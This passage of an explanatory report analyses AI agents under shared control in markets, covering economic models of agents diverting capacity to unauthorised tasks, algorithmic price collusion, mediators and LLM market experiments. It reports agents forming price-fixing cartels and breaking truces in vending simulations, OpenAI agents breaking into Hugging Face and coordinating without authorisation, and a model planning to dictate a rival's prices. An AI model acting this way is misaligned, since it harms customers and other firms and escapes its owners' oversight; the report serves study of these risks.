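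Wages restrain diversion in this economy. If all agents divert more, firms want fewer workers at the old wage, so the wage falls until everyone has a job again. Because workers are now cheaper and useful AI work is scarcer, each remaining unit of that work brings in more profit, so an agent gives up more by diverting it.

The risk of losses across many firms weakens the restraint. Pinter assumes that higher total diversion makes an event that destroys part of every firm's output more likely. One agent's unauthorised actions may harm other companies, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A failure can also spread through a system that many firms share. Pinter cites a study that detected network disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals after a single faulty software update. In the model, such an event cuts profits but leaves the agent's score unchanged.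 A higher risk therefore makes useful work less attractive to the agent, so it diverts more, which raises the risk further.

The economy can therefore have several equilibria. In one of Pinter's examples, where the event would destroy 99% of output, agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of their capacity, depending on what they expect other agents to do.

### What a large controller takes into account

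Up to this point each agent is too small to affect wages or risk, so it ignores its influence on both. Pinter then divides the firms into equal groups and puts the agents of each group under one controller, which serves a share α of all firms. With four controllers, α is 25%. Each controller maximises the sum of its clients' expected profits and the scores from the unauthorised task. If all controllers divert the same positive share x in equilibrium, then

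ψ/(h + x) = m × gY/(1 − x) × [1 − ℓα + α(1 − ℓ)e(1 − x)/g]

The left side is the score a controller gains by diverting slightly more at each firm. The weight ψ measures how much the controller values the score, and h determines how fast the gain declines. When x reaches h, another unit of diversion adds half as much to the score as the first unit.

The right side is the expected profit that the controller gives up. The part before the square brackets is the loss for an agent that serves one small firm. It consists of m, the share of income that firms expect to keep given the risk of the event, and gY/(1 − x), the profit from one more unit of useful AI work at the current wage. For a very small controller, α is close to zero, so the bracket is close to 1 and the condition is nearly the same as for separate agents.

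The term −ℓα means that a large controller loses less from diversion. When one small firm gets more useful AI work, it hires more people at the going wage. This raises wages slightly, and other firms bear almost all of the added cost. If one controller serves every firm, its own clients bear all of it. Workers then take a share ℓ of any additional output, and the clients keep only 1 − ℓ. The controller stops its clients from bidding up each other's wages, much as the owner of both sellers in the pricing game stopped them from undercutting each other.

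The last term in the bracket makes diversion less attractive. Here e is the proportional fall in m per unit of additional diversion. A tiny controller ignores this fall because its agents barely contribute to it, but a large controller's agents contribute a lot, and its clients bear much of the loss. The factor 1 − ℓ appears because the controller counts only the owners' share of the income at risk.

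Both terms are proportional to α, so the number of controllers does not determine which one is larger. Concentrating control raises diversion if

e(1 − x) < gℓ/(1 − ℓ)

and lowers it if the inequality is reversed. Pinter derives this condition for small changes, following a single equilibrium as control becomes more concentrated.

### Diversion when the risk is fixed

If the probability of the event does not depend on diversion, only the wage effect remains, and the equilibrium condition becomes

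ψ = mgT(1 − ℓα)(h + x)/(1 − x)^(1 − g)

A larger α has the same effect as a larger weight ψ on the score. Dividing both sides of the condition by 1 − ℓα gives the condition for tiny controllers, with ψ/(1 − ℓα) in place of ψ. Concentration therefore amplifies an existing conflict of interest. A controller that cared only about its clients' profits would divert nothing, however many firms it served.

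The next table is a worked example that applies this equation to one set of values. It does not appear in Pinter's paper and is not a forecast. The labour exponent is 0.6, the AI exponent is 0.1, and h equals a firm's whole capacity. These values match a survey in which Pinter asked four language models, three times each, for plausible parameters. The models' central estimates of diversion without common risk ranged from 1% to 6.5%, and 2% was the most common answer. The example sets ψ so that tiny controllers divert 2%.

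| Number of controllers | Profit given up per unit diverted, compared with a tiny controller | Capacity diverted | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very many | 100% | 2.0% | none |
| 4 | 85% | 10.5% | −0.9% |
| 2 | 70% | 20.6% | −2.1% |
| 1 | 40% | 46.9% | −5.9% |

The profit column compares controllers at the same level of diversion. With a single controller, the agents spend almost half their capacity on a task that no owner wants. Output falls by a much smaller share because, with an AI exponent of 0.1, the economy does not depend heavily on AI.

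Owners' profits fall by 5.9%, just as wages do, because owners always receive 40% of output in this example. The lower wages make their loss from diversion smaller than it would be at a fixed wage, but do not eliminate it. A cartel harms customers but enriches its members, whereas here the clients lose along with the workers, and only the controller gains, by its own measure.

Concentration can also cause diversion where there was none. A single controller begins to divert capacity from useful work at a ψ only 40% as high as the minimum for tiny controllers. If ψ were half the tiny controllers' minimum, a single controller would divert 11.7% of its capacity, while tiny controllers would divert none.

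The size of the effect depends heavily on h, about which there is little evidence. If the gain in score fell to half its initial value after 10% of capacity, and tiny controllers still diverted 2%, a single controller would divert 16.1% instead of 46.9%. The wage effect also requires the clients to hire from the same pool of workers. A provider with a few clients in each of many separate labour markets would have little influence on wages in any of them.

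Owners could try to reduce the weight on the score, for example with hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for work it has not done. Pinter studies such verification for small agents and finds that moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification makes people better off. In the example above, verification would have to cut ψ by 60% to bring a single controller back to 2%.

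### When diversion endangers the clients

With the exponents from the survey, gℓ/(1 − ℓ) is 0.15. For the risk effect to outweigh the wage effect when diversion is low, diverting another 1% of the economy's AI capacity would have to reduce the income that firms expect to keep by about 0.15%. The language models' central estimates imply a reduction of at most 0.04%, so at those estimates more concentrated control would raise diversion. For instance, in one of the twelve assessments, the event has a 1% probability if agents divert 10% of capacity, and it would reduce income by 10%. Adding this risk to the example lowers a single controller's diversion only from 46.9% to 44.9%.

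The same models also gave much worse possibilities, in which the probability of the event at 10% diversion is between 8% and 30% and people keep only 25% to 60% of their income. With any combination from these ranges, the risk effect is larger when diversion is low, so the survey doesn't settle the direction. Pinter presents the survey as exploratory, and it is weak evidence because it records language models' estimates of what is plausible, not how AI agents behave.

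Pinter's own illustration of the two effects uses different values: a labour exponent of 0.4, an AI exponent of 0.2, h at 10% of capacity and a loss of half of income. It plots diversion for several numbers of controllers and several values of ξ, which measures how strongly diversion raises the probability of the event. The results below come from solving the same condition for the two extreme cases, very many controllers and one.

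| Risk parameter ξ | Very many controllers | One controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.4% | 48.7% |
| 0.45 | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| 1 | 38.4% | 23.5% |

The two effects cancel when ξ is about 0.45. The probability that the event destroys half of income is then about 15%. When ξ is 1, moving from many controllers to one lowers this probability from 32% to 21%.

A single controller can also remove a bad equilibrium. In the example with three equilibria, tiny controllers may get stuck diverting 87% of capacity, because none of them can noticeably reduce the risk alone. A single controller with the same parameters would do best to divert nothing, because it can change every agent's behaviour at once, as in the game with the penalty for mismatched actions.

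Pinter's proofs cover less than these examples might suggest. When risk is fixed, there is exactly one Nash equilibrium in which controllers don't randomise, and all of them divert the same share. When diversion affects risk, a controller's payoff can have more than one peak as its own diversion rises, so a choice that beats all nearby choices may be worse than a distant one. Pinter gives a condition, which holds if the risk is small enough, that rules this out and guarantees at least one equilibrium with equal diversion, but does not prove that it is the only one. For the plotted illustration, Pinter instead searched numerically for profitable deviations in all 21 cases and found none.

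The model also fixes the amount of AI capacity and assigns each firm to a controller in advance. Owners who expected a large controller to divert half their capacity might install less or look for another provider. Pinter leaves competition between AI providers to future work.

### Selling the same pricing software to competitors

Most providers earn money from fees, and their clients can refuse to buy. *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (Harrington, 2022) includes both features in a model of pricing software. A single developer sells an algorithm that can adjust prices to changes in demand that firms cannot track themselves. The developer chooses the algorithm and a fixed fee, two competing firms decide whether to buy, and then each sets a price. A firm that doesn't buy must charge the same price whatever the demand.

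Harrington finds that the developer makes prices respond more strongly to demand but does not raise the average price. This still increases the firms' profits and harms their customers. Britain's competition authority had raised the concern in 2018 that a developer might make its algorithm charge high prices when competing firms both use it, since this would make the algorithm more profitable for them.

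A numerical example shows why. Suppose each firm sells

D − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price)

units at no cost, and D is equally likely to be 8 or 16. The table gives the equilibrium prices in three situations and, for comparison, the prices a cartel would choose. The last two columns are averages over weak and strong demand.

| | Price when demand is weak | Price when demand is strong | Profit per firm | Customers' gain |
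|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm can track demand | 4 | 4 | 32 | 80 |
| Each firm designs its own algorithm | 2.67 | 5.33 | 35.6 | 71.1 |
| Both buy from the developer | 2 | 6 | 36 | 68 |
| Cartel | 4 | 8 | 40 | 40 |

The developer could program the algorithm to charge the cartel's prices, but could not sell it. If one firm bought it, the other would earn 40.5 by not buying and always charging 4.50, compared with 40, before the fee, by buying it too. Sellers that stayed out of a merger had the same advantage.

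A firm that doesn't adopt the algorithm gains nothing from a wider gap between the two prices, because it cannot see demand and its average profit depends only on its rival's average price. If the rival's prices are 2 and 6, the firm would charge 4 and earn 32, so the developer can charge each firm up to 4 for the algorithm. Harrington shows that the harm to customers is greater when the two products are more similar. Competition between firms with in-house algorithms would then push prices close to cost, while the developer's prices would still vary with demand.

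This example also has an equilibrium in which neither firm buys, because a firm that bought alone would gain nothing. When both outcomes are equilibria, Harrington assumes that both firms buy.

The result depends on two restrictions that Harrington derives from competition law. The developer's fee can't depend on its clients' profits, and the algorithm's prices can't depend on whether the rival also uses it. Without these restrictions, Harrington notes, the developer could act as a "cartel manager". In the example, it could program the algorithm to charge 4 and 8 if both firms used it, and an average of 4 otherwise. A firm would then earn 40 by buying and 32 by refusing, so the developer could raise its fee from 4 to 8. Both firms would behave like agents of one controller, even though each had bought the algorithm voluntarily.

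Harrington's developer is therefore less powerful than Pinter's controller, which decides for its clients and weighs the effects on all of them together. But Harrington's model favours the developer by assuming that it has no competitors and that firms can't modify the algorithm. A firm that could adjust the prices might want to, because at prices of 2 and 6 it would gain by undercutting its rival when demand is strong.

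*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes the risk of "hub-and-spoke" collusion, in which competitors coordinate through a common supplier instead of directly with each other. Harrington (2024) responded to lawsuits over shared pricing software by developing a statistical test for an illegal agreement to adopt the same algorithm, presented in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*.

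Competitors may become linked even if they buy from different suppliers. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) points out that algorithms may share training data or a pre-trained model, which can make their predictions about customers similar. Firms can share a component in this way without making the kind of agreement that the Sherman Act forbids.

### Mediators that improve the outcome

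A common intermediary can also help the parties it serves. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, argue that a mediator should influence which AI agents people and firms deploy before those agents interact. The mediator changes the options, payoffs or information that people and firms have but, unlike a controller, leaves the choice to them.

In one of their examples, two parties use AI agents to negotiate a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices, which strengthens its bargaining position. In the only equilibrium, both use cheap models, the second party uses the tool, and each gets 3.90. If the platform hosting the negotiation bans the tool, both still use cheap models, but the first party gets 4.62 and the second gets 3.85.

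The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest possible in this game, so a controller that maximised the sum would choose the same outcome. But the second party loses slightly from the ban. If both parties had used strong models without the tool, they would have received 3.91 and 4.23, more than each got in the original equilibrium. The ban does not lead them to use strong models, because each still prefers the cheap model whatever the other does.

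A mediator can also help when the parties need to match each other. Suppose two agents can communicate in ordinary language or in a structured format, and each party prefers a different one. If they agree on a format, the party that prefers it gets 5 and the other gets 3. If they don't agree, each loses 2. In two equilibria they always match, and their payoffs total 8. In a third they randomise and often fail to match, and the expected total is only 1.83.

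A promised payment can solve this problem, as it did in the game with the penalty for mismatched actions. If the mediator promises 8 to whichever party chooses ordinary language while the other does not, both choose ordinary language. But this solution always favours the same party. To treat them equally, the mediator could toss a coin to choose a format and recommend it to both. Each party would get 4 on average, and neither would gain by ignoring the recommendation if the other followed it.

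Recommendations can make agents behave differently as well as alike. In another example, a platform knows what a user wants but the agents' developers do not. The platform can send each developer a slightly different recommendation, so that the agents suit the user on average without all acting the same way. This could reduce the problem of copies picking the same answer when they should pick different ones.

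Madmon and Tennenholtz also apply their approach to data from bargaining between language models. Two parties each choose one of 13 models to bargain for them, and the data give the average result for each pair of models. Without a mediator, the only equilibrium gives the parties a total of about 0.073. If the platform allows only certain models from Google's Gemini family, the equilibrium total rises by about 11%. If it recommends pairs of models and gives vouchers to parties that follow the recommendation, the total rises by about 30%. The vouchers cost about 10% of the original total, less than the gain.

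These gains depend on the exact rule. If the platform had also allowed Gemini 1.5 Flash, there would have been a second equilibrium in which both parties chose it and did worse than with no mediator. The data cover models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models might need a different rule. The mediator also needs the payoffs for every pair in advance, and here it calculated the best rule from the same data used to measure the improvement.

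Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that intervention can discourage innovation, take an advantage away from one party or harm outsiders, such as the makers of excluded models. They suggest requiring that intervention leave no party worse off, or including those outsiders in the formal model. Neither remedy ensures that the mediator wants the best total outcome. A platform that sells its own models could restrict its users to them for profit, whether or not this improved the bargaining. Under that restriction, the agents on both sides would come from one provider, which could steer them as Pinter's controller does.

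## What have experiments with AI agents in markets shown?

Researchers have put AI agents into many simulated markets and a few real ones, but they almost always give each agent its own profit to maximise. The results therefore mainly show how agents behave under separate control. Any test of joint control needs these results as a baseline, because separately controlled agents often compete less than theory predicts.

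### Algorithms that learned to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known early experiment, which was run before language models could set prices in such studies. The sellers were Q-learning algorithms. Each kept a table estimating how profitable each price would be after each recent combination of prices. It usually charged the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another, and updated the table using the resulting profits.

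Calvano and colleagues found that pricing algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, even though they could not communicate. If one algorithm cut its price, prices stayed low for a while and then gradually rose again. The same pattern appeared when sellers had different costs or faced different demand, and when the number of sellers changed. Each algorithm earned only its own profit, so this resembles collusion between separate owners, not control by one owner.

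The cause of such high prices is uncertain. Hadfield and Koh cite later work suggesting that learning algorithms may explore too little. An algorithm that stops trying low prices too early never learns that undercutting would be profitable, so it charges a high price even if no competitor would punish a price cut.

The algorithms also learned slowly. They needed about a million periods to settle, or 114 years at one price change an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms learned to collude in about 50,000 periods in some runs, which would still take almost six years at the same pace.

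### Two language models set prices

Language models don't need this training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tests them in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. The latest version, from August 2026, adds results for a newer model.

Two firms sell similar products for 300 periods, and each firm has its own pricing agent. A unit costs 1 to produce. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

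100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1]

units. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm. In the Nash equilibrium of a single period, each firm charges 1.47 and earns 22.3. An owner of both firms would charge 1.92 for each product and earn 33.75 from each.

As in the earlier pricing game, separate firms have a reason to undercut each other, but a common owner does not. If one firm cuts its price from 1.92 to about 1.66, its profit rises to about 41 and the other firm's falls to about 20.

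In each period, an agent sees both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with notes it wrote to itself in the previous period. It doesn't know the demand formula or that its rival is a computer, and the two agents can communicate only through their prices.

Fish and colleagues first tested five models as the only seller of a single product. Only GPT-4 found the best price, which it did in all three of its runs, so they used it in the main experiment. Both of their prompts made long-run profit the top priority. The profit prompt repeated that goal, while the undercutting prompt added that charging less than the competitor usually leads to more sales. They ran each prompt 21 times.

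Prices ended up above the competitive level with both prompts. With the profit prompt they were much higher, sometimes even above 1.92, and profits came close to what an owner of both firms would earn. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods for the other main conditions.

| | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium of one period | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.69 | 28.6 |
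| GPT-4, undercutting prompt that prefers earlier profit | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| One owner of both firms (calculated) | 1.92 | 33.75 |

Telling GPT-4 to prefer earlier profit made almost no difference, although impatience should make collusion harder. The tendency to collude did not disappear as models improved, since GPT-5.2 still showed it in runs from February 2026. The median profit in those runs was 29.2, above the average, which suggests that a few runs had unusually low profits.

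Prices also stayed above the competitive level when demand varied randomly, when one product was better than the other, and when the two agents had different prompts. In the last case, the agent with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more than its rival.

Prompt wording also affected profits in auctions. Two GPT-4 agents repeatedly bid for an item that both valued equally, so in equilibrium neither should make a profit. Each agent earned 11.5% of the item's value on average when the prompt stressed that lower bids cost less, but only 0.6% when it stressed that higher bids win more often.

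### Does anyone punish a price cut?

Fish and colleagues looked for an explanation in the agents' notes. Of the 88,419 sentences about the agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one.

To find out whether such notes affect prices, the researchers reset finished runs to an early period and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The researchers also deleted the agent's other notes each time, so neither number measures the effect of the sentence alone. But the deletion was the same in both cases, so it can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

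The agents reacted to each other much less than their notes might suggest. A rival's price cut of 0.10 was followed in the next period by a cut of only about 0.01 with the profit prompt and 0.002 with the undercutting prompt. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with rewards and punishments, because an agent's price follows its rival's and the effect lasts for several periods.

But punishment on this scale would not deter a large price cut. Suppose both agents charge 1.92 and one permanently lowers its price to 1.66. If the other reacts in the proportions measured for the profit prompt, it eventually charges about 1.87. The first agent then earns about 39 per period, compared with 33.75 when both charge 1.92. The agents might react more strongly to a large cut than to the price changes in these data, but checking this would require a different test.

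*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) presents a test that copies a running market, forces one agent in the copy to change its price for one period, and compares the rival's behaviour in the two versions. Both versions use the same random numbers, so any difference should come from the forced change.

The paper applies this test to language models after further training by trial and error. One model trained against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that cheated. Each then played against a copy of itself, and the two pairs earned the same profits. Only the model trained against the cheater punished price cuts enough to protect those profits, and only in four of nine training runs. High prices alone are therefore weak evidence even of a cartel enforced by punishment.

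### More sellers and different models

Other experiments change the rivals or the information that agents receive. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model agents took 195 rounds on average to reach lasting collusion. When one of these agents faced a Q-learning algorithm, the two did not reach lasting collusion within 1,000 rounds in any of twenty runs. The algorithm had stopped learning in ten of the runs and was still learning in the other ten. The language model tried to establish higher prices, but the algorithm did not respond.

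This suggests that similar agents collude more easily. But a Q-learning algorithm is so different from a language model that the experiment can't show whether two language models from different companies would also fail to collude. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that a company could sell competing firms agents that are good at keeping prices high together.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that prices among language models ranged from near the monopoly level to the competitive equilibrium, depending on how the agents were set up. Prices were most competitive when agents received a summary of past prices and could see their rivals' prices. This is surprising because sellers usually need to notice when a rival cheats in order to collude. Against simple programs that undercut their competitors, the language models set high prices that the programs followed,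 which kept prices from falling towards cost.

In the experiment in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 ran all five firms, which chose how much to produce. The four largest, which together had 95% of the market, produced less than in the Nash equilibrium. The smallest, like the outsider in the merger models, produced more than in equilibrium. All five firms earned more than in equilibrium, and the smallest earned over twice its equilibrium profit. The results show that copies of one model can act differently when their positions differ.

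*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that studies of AI agents in markets often include only two agents, which interact through a fixed procedure. Agents in such markets have little opportunity to form a group and interact with outsiders.

### Markets where agents can talk

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), five buyers and five sellers traded for 30 rounds. Language models played both sides, so the buyers could respond strategically too. The agents colluded sooner and more strongly when they were under pressure to make more profit.

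Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a longer simulation called Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a vending machine business. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot AI competed over a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below that price.

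Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was even less reliable. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it broke 11 truces across all runs, while the OpenAI model broke two and Moonshot's Kimi broke one. Different models can therefore agree to coordinate, but their agreements may not last.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* compares two Anthropic models in other business simulations. Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. In one case Fable 5 also planned to supply a competitor at wholesale and then dictate its prices. If the plan had worked, one agent would have controlled another's prices without owning it, and separate control would have become joint control within the market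 itself.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents spent a week trading real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, with a budget of $100 each. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and nobody approved them before they closed.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market, only one of which led to actual exchanges. Everyone had Claude Opus 4.5 in two versions, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12. People with Haiku did not seem to notice their disadvantage, and rated their deals about as fair as people with Opus did.

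The agents in Anthropic's experiment worked for different people, and they haggled even when they all ran on the same model. In a market where every agent ran on Opus, one asked $75 for a folding bicycle, another offered $55, and they settled on $65. Agents can therefore share a model and still have opposed interests. However, Anthropic varied only the strength of the models, not who controlled the agents.

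### An owner may not be in control

The vending and pricing experiments also show that an owner's instructions don't fully determine what an agent does. In the pricing market, Fish and colleagues told the agents to seek profit and never mentioned cooperation. When they asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said no. A seller could ask the same question in good faith and still end up with an agent that keeps prices high.

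In the vending test, Opus 5 wrote that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but it later moved towards similar arrangements. In a harmless case from Project Deal, an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

A single company that runs all the agents may also control them only in name. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, reported on OpenAI agents that had coordinated with each other without authorisation. OpenAI nominally controlled the agents but had not chosen what they did together.

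An analyst can treat the company as the player only if the agents follow it. If the agents jointly pursue their own goal, as in Pinter's model, the analyst has to use that goal in place of the company's profit. If they coordinate only sometimes, treating them as one player will give wrong predictions whenever they don't.

### The closest tests of shared goals and joint control

One experiment, *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), varied whose payoff an agent counts. The sellers, like doctors or mechanics, know which treatment a customer needs, but the customer does not. Some sellers were instructed to be self-interested, some to dislike inequality, and some to pursue efficiency. A fourth group was given no objective.

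When these sellers competed, the self-interested ones and those without an objective charged 8 for either treatment. The efficiency-minded sellers charged 2 for the cheap treatment and 6 for the expensive one. Instructions about other people's payoffs can thus change prices considerably, although these sellers considered their customers' payoffs rather than each other's.

*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) calculates the effect of joint control in a market where sellers set prices and bid for advertising. For some parameter values, a single owner of both sellers would charge less than competing sellers do, because competing sellers bid up the cost of advertising and a single owner can stop its agents from bidding against each other. The paper compares Q-learning sellers with this calculation, but no agent controls both sellers.

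The table lists the situation that each main experiment comes closest to testing.

| Experiment | What varied | Closest situation |
|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Costs, demand, number of sellers | Collusion |
| Fish and colleagues | Prompts, model version, demand | Collusion between copies of one model |
| *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* | Type of rival | Collusion, with similar or different agents |
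| *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* | Size of the firms | Collusion between copies of one model |
| *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* | Pressure to make profit | Collusion |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Which models compete | Collusion between different models |
| Project Deal | Strength of the model | Same model, separate owners |
| *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* | Whose payoff the seller counts | Shared utility, but with customers |

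None of these experiments compares the same agents under separate and joint control. The closest result is that GPT-4 found the monopoly price when it was the only seller of a single product. None of these studies had one agent set both firms' prices to test whether it would reach 1.92.

### An experiment that would isolate joint control

A suitable experiment could add a third firm to the market that Fish and colleagues used. Firms B1 and B2 would form the group, and firm A would be the outsider. Solving for the one-period equilibria gives these predictions.

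| | Price of B1 and B2 | Price of A | Profit of B1 and B2 together | Profit of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate firms | 1.37 | 1.37 | 24.0 | 12.0 |
| One controller for B1 and B2 | 1.54 | 1.43 | 29.1 | 18.0 |
| One controller for all three | 2.00 | 2.00 | 50.0 | 25.0 |

In one treatment, the agents for B1 and B2 would each maximise their own profit. In another, two agents would still decide separately, but each would maximise the pair's combined profit. In a third, a single agent would set both prices to maximise combined profit. In every treatment, A would have the same model and instructions, and the agents for B1 and B2 would see the same data. Otherwise a single agent might do better just because it knew the sales of both products.

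The researchers would have to compare the treatments with each other as well as with the predictions. Separate language models may already charge well above 1.37, and if all three firms' prices drift towards 2.00 without a shared controller, putting two of the firms under one controller may raise prices little further. Each treatment would also need several prompt wordings, since one sentence in a prompt can change prices substantially. To separate the effect of shared control from the effect of using the same model, the researchers could run B1 and B2 on the same model in half of the runs and on different models in the other half.

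An experimenter could not tell shared utility from a common controller in this market, because both lead to an equilibrium price of 1.54. Telling them apart would require a second market where two agents gain only if both change at once, such as the earlier example with a one-off cost of starting to trade.

Researchers could use a third market to test whether joint control can destroy trade, as it does in the money-model example where c = 5 and s = 3. They could start from *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source environment from Microsoft in which AI agents for customers and businesses find each other, negotiate and pay. Researchers would need to let the agents spend what they earn and put several of them under one controller.

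## Does joint control concentrate wealth and power?

Joint control concentrates decisions by definition. Its effect on wealth and power is less clear, partly because these words cover three quantities: the jointly controlled group's share of the economy's money, its share of the utility that trade produces, and its power over the terms on which outsiders trade. That power depends on how much outsiders would lose if the group refused to trade with them.

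The table uses the earlier money model with outsider A and the pair B1 and B2, where a = d = 1, b = 4 and each agent starts with a third of the money. If there are several equilibria, it shows the one with the highest total payoff. The first number in each cell is for separate control and the second is for joint control.

| What a member gains per dollar | Pair's money share | Pair's payoff | A's payoff |
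|---|---|---|---|
| 3 from A, nothing from the other member | 67% → 50% | 1.33 → 1.5 | 1.33 → 2 |
| 5 from A, nothing from the other member | 50% → 50% | 2.5 → 2.5 | 2 → 2 |
| 5 from A, 3 from the other member | 50% → 67% | 2.5 → 2 | 2 → 0.33 |

At full trade, the pair holds half the money with or without joint control, because A and the pair each pass on everything they receive. In the first row, joint control lowers the pair's share of the money but raises its payoff, because B2 starts trading instead of holding its savings. In the last row, joint control raises the pair's share of the money and, if the payoffs are comparable, its share of the total benefit (from 56% to 86%), but lowers its payoff.

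Only power changes in the middle row. Suppose B1 alone refuses to trade and keeps its quarter of the money. A can then spend everything on B2, and its payoff falls from 2 to 1.5. If a controller withdraws both members, A is left alone with half the money and gets 0.5. With ten separate members, one member's refusal would reduce A's payoff by only 0.1, but a controller that withdrew all ten would still reduce it by 1.5.

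The controller may have trouble using this power. Refusing would cut the pair's own payoff from 2.5 to 0.5, so A might not believe the threat. The threat would be more believable if B1 and B2 could supply each other, since they would then lose less by refusing.

### Counting controllers instead of agents

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the firms' squared percentage market shares (Department of Justice, *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*). It is close to zero in a market with many small firms and 10,000 in a market with one firm.

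The Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2000) describes a market with ten equal firms, which has an HHI of 1,000. If the ten firms were AI agents and one controller directed six of them, the market would have five decision-makers, one with a 60% share and four with 10% each. The HHI would rise to 3,600 + 400 = 4,000, even if each agent's sales stayed the same.

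*Measuring Diversity in Heterogeneous Information Networks* (2020) uses the reciprocal of the index, which is easier to picture. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated. The market with ten agents therefore has ten effective competitors if the agents are separate and two and a half if one controller directs six of them. The paper also warns that concentration is much harder to measure when firms own or control parts of each other.

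The difference matters in law. Under the American merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and the Department of Justice presumes that a merger harms competition if it leads to such a market and raises the index by more than 100 points. If four of ten equal agents merged, they would meet both conditions, because the index would rise from 1,000 to 2,200.

The HHI by controller is a poor measure of how concentrated wealth is, because it can differ widely from the HHI by owner. If six of ten equal-sized firms rent their agents from one provider that steers them all, as in Pinter's model, the HHI is 4,000 by controller but still 1,000 by owner, because the profits go to ten different owners. If two companies each own five agents, and all ten agents compete with one another, the HHI is 5,000 by owner and 1,000 by decision-maker.

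### When interests overlap

Agents that give some weight to each other's profits are somewhere between one actor and several. An adjusted index allows for this by adding up

share × share × λ

over all pairs of agents. Each agent is also paired with itself, with λ = 1, and each pair of different agents counts twice, once in each direction. For two equal sellers with λ = 0.5, the total is 2,500 + 2,500 + 1,250 + 1,250 = 7,500. The ordinary index would be 5,000, and a single controller would bring it to 10,000.

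The reason for weighting by λ can be seen in the quantity market from the merger examples, where the profit on each unit is 12 minus the total number of units sold. When an agent sells one more unit, it earns that profit but lowers the profit on every other unit by 1. It counts this loss in full on its own sales and at the weight λ on the other agent's. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so

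profit per unit = own sales + λ × the other agent's sales

With two equal sellers, profit per unit divided by total sales is (1 + λ)/2. This ratio equals the adjusted index divided by 10,000, and is 0.5 at λ = 0, 0.75 at λ = 0.5 and 1 at λ = 1. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 increases profit per unit from 4 to about 5.1.

Weak utility sharing adds up when there are many agents. A hundred agents with 1% of the market each have an HHI of only 100. If each agent gives a weight of 0.2 to every other agent, the adjusted index is 2,080, which is above the level at which US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated.

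Economists developed this kind of index for companies that have the same large shareholders. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017) applied it to US airlines in *Anti-Competitive Effects Of Common Ownership*. Counting common ownership raised measured concentration by ten times the increase that antitrust authorities presume likely to enhance market power. They also linked common ownership to higher ticket prices, but other economists have questioned the evidence. The index depends on market shares, which may respond to prices, so a correlation between the index and prices does not show which causes which.

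A higher index doesn't guarantee less competition, even in theory. In *Characteristics Design* (2026), firms give weight to their rivals' profits and choose both their products' features and their output. The net effect of common ownership depends on how these two choices interact.

Finding λ is also a problem. *Exploring Correlation Patterns in the Ethereum Validator Network* (2024) replaces it with something easier to observe in staking pools, which combine many people's deposits to help run the Ethereum blockchain. The more software and operators two pools share, the more nearly they count as one. The same method could be used for AI agents that run on the same model, but it would measure how likely the agents are to fail or act alike, not whether they share an interest.

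### Could a superintelligence be useless to everyone else?

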